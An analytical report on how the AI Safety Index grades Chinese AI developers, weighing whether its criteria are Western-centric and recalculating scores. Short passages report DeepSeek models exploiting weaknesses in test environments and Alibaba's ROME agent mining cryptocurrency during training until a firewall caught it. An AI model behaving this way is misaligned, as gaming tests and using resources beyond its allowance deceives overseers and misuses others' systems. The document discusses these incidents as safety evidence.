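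DeepSeek has a commercial reason for this work, since cheating spoils its training and test results, but the controls are still a safety practice. One of the four indicators in the Index's Existential Safety domain covers technical controls that detect and prevent misaligned behaviour during internal use, and DeepSeek's controls at least partly fit that description. DeepSeek has used the platform for its models since V3.2, so some of the controls may already have been running when reviewers gave the company an F in that domain. The paper came out in September 2026, three months too late for the reviewers to know about them. It would probably earn DeepSeek some credit on that indicator, but it does not cover how the company would control much more capable systems.

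Access controls block particular loopholes without removing the model's tendency to look for them. Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, audited the logs of its tests on V4 Pro 0813 and saw some tendency to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, although Concordia found few exact shortcuts. This behavior in the released model was a milder form of what DeepSeek's engineers had described in training.

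The infrastructure paper also shows that DeepSeek's training and evaluation work includes tasks on exploiting security flaws, so the company must have some idea of how well its models can attack software. It has not published the level of ability at which it would delay a release or add safeguards.

### Z.ai

Z.ai answered the 2026 survey, so missing evidence is a less convincing explanation for some of its low marks. The survey had sixteen questions on whistleblowing, yet the Future of Life Institute found no clear channel through which Z.ai's staff could report concerns. Unless Z.ai skipped those questions, it evidently had little to describe. Z.ai and DeepSeek both got an F in Governance and Accountability, though DeepSeek's grade was based on much thinner evidence.

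The survey probably helped Z.ai in other areas. The Institute calls the company more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with some safety research built into its products and some protection against threats from models it uses internally. Outsiders can seldom observe how a company uses its own models, so Z.ai's account is likely to be the main evidence for that protection.

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and keep control. A late-2025 sheet from the Future of Life Institute lists him as Peng Zhang, with the family name last. He was the only corporate leader from the eight companies then in the Index to sign. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had also signed. The sheet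 lists no signatures from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Zhang's public support for a ban is somewhat at odds with the reviewers' description of Z.ai's approach to existential safety as "complete passivity". His Western counterparts avoided taking that position. But his signature doesn't commit the company to anything specific, such as a point at which it would stop, and Z.ai has since released more capable models quickly. The Institute counts the signature under Information Sharing, which is reasonable because it shows what Zhang is willing to say in public.

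The release of GLM-5.3 is better evidence because Z.ai had to act. On 14 August 2026, Axios reported that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that Z.ai evaluated the model's safety with vetted security partners and published the model's scores on the cyber benchmarks CyberGym and ExploitBench.

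Z.ai reported GLM-5's CyberGym score only as a measure of ability, but it treated GLM-5.3's hacking ability as a reason to change how it released the model. It also brought in outsiders for GLM-5.3, after telling the Institute that it had commissioned no external testing for GLM-5. Both changes address weaknesses behind Z.ai's F in Risk Assessment, at least for cyber risks.

How far they address them depends on details that Z.ai could publish. The company announced the length of the delay in advance, so it is unclear whether a bad result would have extended it. The security partners may have been looking for faults in the model, or using it to find and fix faults in their own software before attackers could exploit them. The second use would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't be an independent test of the safeguards.

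The delay was also temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and they can withdraw access later. Z.ai can't withdraw access once people have downloaded the weights. A short delay may be enough if defenders use it well, but it does much less to limit misuse over the following year.

People were using Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha before the company confirmed that the model was its own. Developers sometimes release models anonymously to get unbiased feedback. While a model is anonymous, nobody outside the company can connect it to the company's safety documents or count its failures against the right developer.

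### Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba's safety strategy as having two layers, one at the level of the Qwen models and one in Alibaba's security team. Alibaba returned no survey, so this description probably comes from public material. It broadly matches CAICT's account of the company.

Two layers make sense because one can catch failures the other misses. In the ROME incident, training had not stopped the agent from mining cryptocurrency, but the firewall detected it.

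Someone who downloads an open Qwen model gets only the first layer, which often did poorly in CAICT's tests of coding models. The two layers are therefore more reassuring for Alibaba's best model, whose weights the company keeps private, than for the many Qwen models that people run themselves.

The description also leaves open whether either team can stop a release. This matters because CAICT warns that safety staff at large companies often have little influence outside their own department. Alibaba's reports to investors are worth checking because they may name the committee or executive responsible. A record of a release that the safety team had delayed would be more convincing than an organisation chart, which wouldn't settle the question on its own.

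The Institute says that Alibaba discloses its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the developers did not intend or want, more openly than its peers do. ROME is the clearest public example. Alibaba's researchers reported the mining in their paper, and outsiders would probably never have learned of it otherwise.

Finding an incident through a firewall is different from running a programme of tests. The Institute found no mention of scheming evaluations in Qwen 3.5 Max's documentation. Alibaba has shown that it can notice misbehaviour and will sometimes report it, but not that it looks for it before each release. Penalising the company for the incident it published would be a mistake, because that would discourage other developers from disclosing theirs.

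The disclosures about ROME and DeepSeek's sandboxes appear in engineers' accounts of how they built and trained agents, so a reviewer who searched only for safety policies would miss both. The disclosures are also more specific than most policies, because the engineers had to explain what went wrong before they could describe the fix.

### Moonshot and ByteDance

Moonshot is a useful comparison with Z.ai because in July 2026 American and British government testers found Kimi K3's safeguards against cyber misuse ineffective. On 29 October, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. The timing is consistent with a response to the tests, although Moonshot may have had other reasons.

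The value of the limits depends on whether Moonshot applies them only in its own service or also trains them into the weights. The two governments could measure the difference by repeating their July tests on both the service and the latest weights. Moonshot's announcement shows only that the company intended to limit such use.

ByteDance is an example of why readers need more than a department's name. The same newsletter's brief of 15 October referred to the company's "new safety department". TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes it more fully, based on a report in the Chinese outlet IT Home. The department sits at the top level of the company, alongside Seed, Flow and Douyin. Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee livestreaming and platform responsibility at TikTok, runs it.

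ByteDance reportedly built the department from a data team it had set up in 2023. The work TechNode lists is finding data, generating synthetic data, cleaning it, setting standards and evaluating quality. All of this can affect safety, since a model learns from its data, but none of it is obviously red-teaming or research on loss of control. The department's high position might give safety staff more influence than they would have inside a product division. But the department might equally do only data work, despite having "safety" in its name. A list of the staff's duties and examples of decisions they had changed would help to show which is the case.

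### Has Z.ai published a safety framework?

In a late 2025 indicator sheet on the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai as a signatory with a published safety framework and implementation in progress. The Institute's Summer 2026 report says that Z.ai has no published framework. One of these statements is wrong, unless Z.ai withdrew a document in between or the Institute changed its definition of a framework.

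Z.ai's 2025 entry names no document and gives no source, but one clue to its origin is that its wording is almost identical to OpenAI's. The entries for Anthropic and xAI share a sentence saying that most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks are fully operational, which the sheet attributes to their survey responses. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta both say that the extent of implementation is not clear.

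These repeated phrases look like options from a multiple-choice question. In the Summer 2026 grading sheets, the entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai also share a sentence about having released the version of the model that went through its final safety evaluations. The 2025 entry "published" for Z.ai was therefore probably the company's own survey answer, which the Institute may have copied without seeing a framework.

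The 2026 statement rests mainly on a search that found nothing. Such evidence is often weak, but this search had several chances to find a published framework. The Institute collected documents until 3 June and had access to the material behind SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks. Z.ai also completed the 2026 survey, which had nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, and it would have had good reason to send a link if it had already published a framework.

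Zhang and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a framework. In Winter 2025, the Index's reviewers gave Z.ai a D- for Safety Frameworks, while Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, each got a D+. So the reviewers don't seem to have been grading a substantial document from Z.ai, even when the indicator sheet listed one.

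One reason for caution about the 2026 statement is that the Institute uses the same sentence in its recommendations for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which suggests that it did not write the sentence specifically for Z.ai. But the report's findings on safety frameworks also name Z.ai among the four companies without a framework, so the statement is unlikely to be a copying error.

Z.ai most likely counted something in 2025 that the Institute did not accept in 2026, such as an internal policy or the safety pages of a technical report. Alternatively, the 2025 sheet may contain a clerical mistake, since the 2026 evidence file seems to have another company's answers in Alibaba's column. It is less likely that every searcher missed a Chinese-language framework, because Z.ai could easily have pointed it out.

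If Z.ai produced a framework as good as Meta's, its mark for Safety Frameworks might rise from a D- to a C-. That would add about 0.17 to its overall score of 0.88 and raise its overall grade from a D- to a D, still far from the leading companies.

Until someone identifies the document, a careful grader should record that Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and apparently said in 2025 that it had published a framework, but that the Institute had found none by June 2026. The Institute could resolve this by asking Z.ai for a title, a date and a link. An internal plan might help explain how Z.ai decided to delay GLM-5.3, but it wouldn't fulfil the Seoul commitment, which was to publish a framework.

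## Testing the charge that the criteria are Western-centric

Critics of the AI Safety Index can argue that it grades companies on things that Chinese companies have little reason to produce. If they are right, finding more documents would not help DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The index gives credit for voluntary safety plans, whistleblowing policies and participation in schemes such as the G7's Hiroshima process and the EU's code of practice. A Chinese company that files its models with the regulator, labels its output as the law requires and signs the December 2024 commitments gets little credit for doing so.

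The clearest statements of this charge come from the graders themselves. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute cautioned that it scored companies on norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Wan and colleagues conceded something similar about Stanford's transparency index. In Summer 2026, the institute still called a fair comparison between Chinese and American companies "challenging" and suggested that the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China "may at least in part reflect differences in regulatory expectations".

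The charge could mean that some indicators cover practices that only make sense within Western institutions, in which case the Chinese companies would lose most of their marks on items tied to foreign bodies. It could also mean that work done under Chinese law earns less credit than comparable work done elsewhere. The Chinese companies would then get lower marks than Western companies for doing much the same thing.

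### The Institute's adjustments for Chinese regulation

The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation at the front of the grading sheets and a shorter one at the start of each domain. The briefings are meant to help reviewers judge Chinese companies within their own regulatory system, instead of assuming that every country relies on voluntary promises and public documents.

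According to the briefing, China's national laws and regulations have the most force, because a company that breaks them can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover and can lose its licence. Local AI regulations mostly promote the industry through subsidies and other incentives. Technical standards carry no penalties of their own, but regulators use them to decide whether a company has met its binding duties. Drafts and policy documents have no legal force, though companies often adjust to them early to stay on good terms with the authorities.

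The Institute does not tell reviewers how to turn any of this into a grade, so the briefing may greatly change some reviewers' grades and leave others unchanged. The Institute says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards not yet in force, which are common in China.

In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers had commended several practices required by Chinese regulation. It said that duties such as content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators.

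Watermarking is the best example of grading that runs against the charge of bias. In the Summer 2026 sheets, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba share a single "yes", and among the Western developers only Google DeepMind has a text watermark in use. The entry for the Chinese companies cites the national labelling standard and the government's enforcement of it, but describes no check of the companies' own products. The Institute seems to have assumed that the companies comply with this legal duty, which is generous to them.

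The treatment is less even elsewhere. Provisions of the EU code and American state laws appear beside individual indicators, while Chinese rules appear only in the summary for the whole domain. The Institute says the EU and American provisions are context, not a marking scheme. Still, a reviewer grading bug bounties sees that the EU code mentions them but has to turn back several pages to find the Chinese rules.

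The most important omission is in Risk Assessment, which leaves out the most extensive assessment that Chinese companies must carry out. The general briefing describes the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 as the method companies use for the safety assessment that Chinese law requires before launch. But the summary for Risk Assessment classes national laws and technical standards as not applicable, presumably because the domain is about severe risks and the standard's 31 risks are mostly about content.

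The Institute's other safeguard is having Yi Zeng on the panel. Zeng heads Beijing-AISI and co-chairs the World Internet Conference's AI committee, so he knows the Chinese system firsthand. The other six reviewers in Summer 2026 work in the United States, Canada or Britain. Zeng can correct misunderstandings in his written comments, but he has little influence on the averages. If five reviewers graded a domain and Zeng raised his grade for a company by one full letter, the company's domain score would rise by 0.2 and its overall score by about 0.03. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which domains he graded or whether he graded Chinese companies more generously than his colleagues did.

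### Sorting the 37 indicators

The table sorts the indicators by what a Chinese company would need in order to do well on them. An indicator counts as tied to Western institutions if it depends on a foreign or foreign-led scheme, a Western legal model or a kind of public lobbying that has no close Chinese equivalent.

| Domain | Any company could meet | Tied to Western institutions | Chinese law already imposes a duty |
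|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 7 | 0 | 2 (watermarking, user privacy) |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 2 | 2 (company structure, quality of whistleblowing policy) | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 3 | 6 (Hiroshima process, EU code, Seoul commitments, the Institute's survey, the superintelligence statement, policy engagement) | 1 (incident reporting) |
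| Total | 26 | 8 | 3 |

Several of these placements are debatable. American researchers built most of the safety benchmarks, and 38 of the 45 institutions behind TrustLLM are in the United States. The table still treats the benchmarks as open to any company because a company needs no foreign membership to have its model tested, and because Z.ai and Alibaba did comparatively well on them. The indicator on technical safety research also depends on how safety is defined. It excludes papers on hallucination, which was the only subject of CAICT's published benchmark update in early 2025. By the Institute's definition, Anthropic has published 46 relevant papers since 2023 and Alibaba has published four. DeepSeek and Z.ai have published none, the same as the Western developers xAI and Mistral.

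Chinese developers can meet some of the eight Western-tied indicators. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and answers the survey, and its chief executive signed the superintelligence statement. The EU's AI law covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, so its code of practice is relevant to a Chinese developer with European customers. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised all three Chinese companies to consider signing the code, and gave Meta similar advice. Its main recommendations to the Chinese companies in Summer 2026 no longer mention the code, although the indicator remains.

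The company structure criterion rewards legal commitments that put safety ahead of profit. Its leading examples, Anthropic and OpenAI, are public benefit corporations, an American legal form. The sheets list DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba simply as for-profit companies, but they list Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral the same way.

The critics have a stronger case on the quality of whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute scores each policy on 29 points, some specific to AI and the rest drawn from an international standard, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It also tells reviewers that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially on AI safety. Chinese companies therefore have no domestic model to copy.

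| Company | Quality of whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 |
| Meta | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 |

Mistral is a French company and the EU directive is part of its legal environment, yet it scores no better than Alibaba. The Institute gives no points where it has no information, so the low scores partly reflect a lack of disclosure. Z.ai skipped the survey's section on whistleblowing, so its zero doesn't show that it has no policy. Alibaba's score comes from a code of ethics filed with the American securities regulator in 2014. The code forbids retaliation and refers to separate whistleblower rules that the company may update. If those rules exist and are better than the code, Alibaba could raise its score by publishing them.

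Complying with Chinese law doesn't always improve a company's score on the three indicators where the law imposes a duty. On privacy, the Interim Measures forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and require them to answer users' requests to see or delete their data. The Institute's indicator instead measures whether a company trains on users' inputs by default and whether customers can run its best models privately. All nine companies train on at least some users' inputs by default, so obeying the Chinese rule earns no credit on that point.

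Chinese providers must respond to incidents by removing unlawful content, retraining the model where necessary and reporting to the authorities. The Institute acknowledges this duty but points out that it isn't directly about catastrophic events. The duty overlaps with what the indicator measures but doesn't cover the cases that worry the reviewers most.

### Recalculating the grades

If Western-tied indicators caused the low grades, the Chinese companies should score much higher once the domains containing those indicators are removed. The published scores allow a rough test of this, assuming that the remaining domains keep equal weights and that the Institute rounded each domain score down to the nearest letter grade, as it appears to do with the overall scores. A D then covers scores from 1.0 to just under 1.3, a D- covers 0.7 to just under 1.0, and an F covers anything below 0.7.

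Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 is the average of six domain scores, so those scores add up to 5.28. Its D in Information Sharing is worth between 1.0 and 1.3, so the other five scores add up to between 3.98 and 4.28 and average 0.80 to 0.86. Its F in Governance and Accountability is worth between 0 and 0.7, so dropping that domain instead gives an average of 0.92 to 1.06. The same method gives the other results below.

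| Company | Published score | Without Information Sharing | Without Governance and Accountability | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.92–1.06 | 0.82–1.07 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.84–0.90 | 0.73–0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.42–0.56 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.24–1.32 | 1.24–1.32 | 1.13–1.33 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.81–1.87 | 2.01–2.07 | 1.77–1.92 |

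Dropping Information Sharing, which has six of the eight Western-tied indicators, lowers the average scores of all three Chinese companies because they did better in that domain than they did on average elsewhere. Dropping Governance and Accountability helps Z.ai, which might rise to a D if its score there was 0.28 or lower, but makes little difference to Alibaba. DeepSeek gets an F in every version.

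Google DeepMind leads Z.ai by 1.13 points in the published scores. Without the two disputed domains, its lead would be between 0.7 and 1.1 points. Those domains may therefore account for part of the lead, but most of it comes from Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety and Current Harms. None of these four domains contains an indicator that depends on joining a Western scheme.

A more generous test keeps all six domains and gives the Chinese companies Google DeepMind's grades in the two disputed ones, a B- and a C-. Z.ai would then score between 1.28 and 1.55, Alibaba between 1.22 and 1.42, and DeepSeek between 0.92 and 1.19. Z.ai and Alibaba would be close to Meta, and DeepSeek would no longer fail, but all three would still be well below Google DeepMind's 2.01. These increases are roughly the most that Western-centric criteria could account for if every mark lost in those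 domains were unfair. Many of the lost marks are fair. For example, nothing in Chinese law or custom obviously prevents DeepSeek from publishing its system prompt.

These tests treat whole domains as fair or unfair, and reviewers don't have to weight the indicators equally. If they did, the EU code and the Hiroshima process would together make up one thirtieth of the overall score, and a company that went from no credit to an A on both would gain 0.13. DeepSeek's letter grade would stay the same, but Z.ai would reach 1.01 and Alibaba 1.00, just enough for a D. Z.ai and Alibaba could therefore raise their letter grades by signing both, without any further safety testing.

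At equal weights, the three whistleblowing indicators count for nearly four times as much as the EU code and the Hiroshima process combined. They make up an eighth of the overall score, so the difference between nothing and an A on all three is worth 0.5 points. A realistic gain would be smaller, since not even Anthropic comes near full marks on the quality of its policy. Whistleblowing is still the criterion where a challenge to the grades on cultural grounds could make the most difference.

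### Western failures and Chinese warnings

Defenders of the Index can point out that Western companies fail too. Mistral, which is based in the EU, has the lowest score, and xAI has an F. This is good evidence that being Western isn't enough to pass, but weaker evidence that the indicators are neutral, since a company can also fail a biased test by doing badly on the fair questions.

The Future of Life Institute's handling of pledges is better evidence, because it evidently gave no more credit for signing the Western-led pledge than for signing the Chinese one. Mistral signed the Western-led Seoul commitments but published no framework. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed the Chinese commitments of December 2024 and, according to the Institute, published no frameworks either. The Institute marked both pledges "just for reference". Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F for Safety Frameworks, while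 Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- that reflects their safety teams.

The sheets even give the Chinese document slightly too much credit. They date the companies' signing to 2024 but quote the July 2025 revision, including a promise to prevent misuse in "frontier fields" that was not in the December 2024 text.

Another reply is that Chinese authorities worry about the same dangers. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is policy guidance with no legal force. According to the Institute's summary, it has much in common with the Index:

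- It warns of loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival, and says AI must always remain under human control.
- It covers the danger that AI will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.
- It recommends regular safety tests with risks sorted by type and severity, and asks developers to check whether their models could escape control.
- It calls for a database of AI vulnerabilities and for developers to share information about threats, including across borders.

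TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026, too late for the Institute's reviewers, who had only version 2.0 to go on.

Other Chinese documents support the same conclusion. A recommended national standard on risk management lists misuse in weapons development and loss of control among the sources of AI risk. A draft standard from Shanghai names malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as possible high-risk capabilities of large models. Of these capabilities, however, the draft requires companies to evaluate only a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

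TC260's guidance weakens the argument that dangerous-capability evaluations are a foreign preoccupation, because a developer that followed it would already do some of the work that the Risk Assessment domain rewards. The developer might keep the results private, since the guidance is mainly about running the tests, not publishing them. A company with an empty column in the Institute's file could therefore be following the Chinese guidance without disclosing its results, or ignoring the guidance.

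### Is deference to government a safety strategy?

The reviewers' harshest comment on the Chinese companies is that leaving existential safety to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". A Chinese executive might answer that a private company should not set national policy on existential safety, and that waiting for the state is the responsible course. Some American critics of self-regulation would agree that governments should decide.

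However, the Chinese government has so far left much of the work undone. The Future of Life Institute notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or says how to assess them. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but its regulation doesn't specify the risks and doesn't apply to models from Beijing or Zhejiang, where the three companies develop theirs. If a company waits for government instructions, its next model may go untested for these dangers. The reviewers have the better argument on this point, and it doesn't depend on Western norms.

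"Complete passivity" is still a poor description of Z.ai. The company told the Institute that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but no public one. It also reported a formal process for managing the risks of models it uses internally, covering scheming, automated AI research, cyber offence and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). It said it keeps logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs live. Its safety team has at least ten technical staff, who work mainly on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

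Nobody has checked Z.ai's survey answers, but they describe a company that does some safety work without being told to. They don't set out a credible plan for controlling systems more capable than people, so a low grade is defensible. DeepSeek and Alibaba returned no survey, so reviewers had much less reason to doubt that those companies do safety work only when told to.

In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as progress. This is compatible with the Institute's other judgement about deference, because a company can accept orders in a crisis and still plan for one beforehand, but Z.ai could reasonably find the two judgements confusing.

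### The objection that Chinese standards encode censorship

Some critics think foreign observers trust Chinese safety rules too much. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argues that Western researchers have exaggerated how far Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. One of his examples is Singer, who reads the December 2024 commitments as evidence of a shared concern about catastrophic risk.

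Colville reads the commitments alongside the national standard for generative AI services. Ten of the 17 original signatories had input into the standard, and its list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". He concludes that the signatories probably understand safety as a Party-led project that puts political security first. On this reading, a promise to red-team a model may largely mean checking that its answers are politically acceptable.

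He supports this with sample test questions that one of the main bodies behind the standard helped write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and the history of Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. They can also class academic research or public art as terrorism and extremism.

Colville also asked three chatbots, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1-0528, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. GLM and R1 recommended none and instead praised the Chinese government's work on behalf of ethnic groups. Qwen3 suggested some programmes but added official language about national unity. GLM also denied that Taiwan had gone through any democratisation.

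A couple of questions are too few to show how often the models behave this way, though CAISI's larger test found that Chinese models sometimes repeat official narratives. Colville's inference about the commitments is less well supported. Helping to draft a standard doesn't commit a company to one meaning of safety, and 23 of the 31 risks fall outside the "core socialist values" group. DeepSeek has since paid for tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, which are unrelated to political content.

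His objection rules out the simplest remedy for Western-centrism, which is to give a company full credit for passing the regulator's assessment, because part of that credit would reward the company for withholding information about Uyghurs or Taiwan from its users. A grader would have to separate the duties that protect users, such as labelling and data protection, from those that protect the Party. The Index already does this to some extent by giving credit for watermarking and incident reporting but not for filing itself.

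None of the 37 indicators measures political censorship. Freedom of expression would be an obvious criterion if the Institute had simply written Western values into the Index, and including it would probably lower the marks of all three Chinese companies. In this respect the Index is more lenient towards them than CAISI.

### Which parts of the charge survive

The charge is most convincing when applied to the pre-launch assessment that Chinese law requires. An F in Risk Assessment does not reflect it. If the three companies complied, they tested the models behind their public services in China. That testing may reveal little about biological weapons, and outsiders can't see the results, so it would not justify a high grade. But a reviewer should record it as an assessment of content risks with unknown results, rather than as no assessment.

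The Institute also seems to treat legal compliance differently for Chinese and Western companies. It tells all three Chinese companies that their rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Yet it says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and reviewers gave those frameworks credit for their contents. One of Anthropic's two documents is called a Frontier Compliance Framework. It isn't obvious that work done to satisfy a regulator shows more leadership when the company is American than when it is Chinese.

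Disclosure rules explain some of the difference. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, while China's filing system sends most of the evidence to officials. A reviewer can read Anthropic's document and find its weaknesses, but has no comparable document from DeepSeek. The Index therefore favours legal systems that require publication. This is sensible for a foreign buyer or government, since neither can rely on evidence it isn't allowed to see. But a low grade can result from where a company must send its evidence as well as from how much work it did.

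The complaint about foreign schemes is true but has little effect, though it could change the letter grades of Z.ai and Alibaba, which are both close to a D. The whistleblowing criteria rely on European and international models and count missing information as zero. But Chinese employees who discover that an AI model is dangerous may need protection at least as much as American ones, so the Institute has good reason to keep asking for it.

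The Institute could correct much of the remaining unfairness through its own survey, which has four sections but none on regulatory filings. It could ask each Chinese company for the date of its last self-assessment, the model version assessed, and a summary of any tests for severe risks. It could also ask Western companies which of their published documents the law now requires. Reviewers could then apply the same rule to both groups, either crediting legally required work or crediting only work that goes beyond the law.
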